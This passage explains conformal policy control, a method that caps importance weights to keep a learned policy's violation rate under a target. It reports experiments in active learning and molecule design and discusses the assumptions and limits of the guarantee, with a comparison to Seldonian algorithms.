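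In the second experiment, a model chose which records to add to its training data, preferring those it was most uncertain about. The three datasets covered a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and medical care use. The researchers marked unusual records as likely to violate an artificial constraint. The capped policy kept violations within the 20% target, and in some cases the final model predicted better than one trained without the cap. Each test started with only about ten calibration records. With so few, the allowance for the next record uses up the whole 20% once its weight exceeds about 2.5, so the policy could change only a little at first.

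The third experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and the loss was 1 if a sequence broke the rules of the test problem. The share of invalid sequences rose above 80% over 20 rounds of training towards higher scores when there was no cap. With a cap, the chosen target controlled this share. Targets above 60% gave slightly better final scores than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer trials on invalid sequences.

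A limit of 60% is far too loose for a safety certificate, and an invalid sequence in a simulation causes no harm. The experiments show that the method can control frequent violations with little data, but they do not test it on rare failures, where the safe policy's data may contain no example of the harm.

### What the guarantee covers

The method depends on the starting policy being safe. If that policy's true risk is above α, even the lowest cap gives no protection. A developer can first certify the starting policy using data from that policy's own runs, for instance with the zero-failure rule, but that certificate has its own chance of error.

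The cap also prevents the agent from trying anything the safe policy never does, since β times zero is zero. The formal guarantee requires every policy to give positive probability to the same actions. A controller that always takes the same action in a given situation therefore provides no data for judging an alternative. Both policies' action probabilities must also be known, and estimating them adds errors that the theorem does not cover.

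The situations the agent meets must also have the same distribution under both policies. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that answers separate questions, but a robot's actions affect what it meets next. A developer would then have to treat each run as one action, and the weights would again multiply over the steps. If the distribution of situations changes for other reasons, the developer has to recalibrate or accept some loss of control.

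Finally, the guarantee limits only the expected loss, which, like conformal coverage, is an average over calibration sets. In the three-route example, the safe policy takes the most dangerous route about ten times in 1,000 trips. There is a 2.8% chance that none of ten such trips ends in a collision. If none does, the search accepts β = 3, which has a true collision rate of 5.9%, and on a finer grid it would continue to a rate of nearly 9%.

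A Seldonian algorithm limits the chance of such an unlucky choice to δ, but needs more data. Even after the cap has reduced the largest weight to 5, the algorithm would need many held-out trips under the safe policy to show with 95% confidence that the robot's collision rate at β = 1 is below 5%. It would need about 9,000 using a normal approximation, or about 670,000 using Hoeffding's inequality. Conformal policy control typically accepts the same cap after 1,000 trips. Prinster and colleagues also point out that a Seldonian test can only accept or reject a finished policy, while the cap can turn an unsafe policy into one that meets the target.
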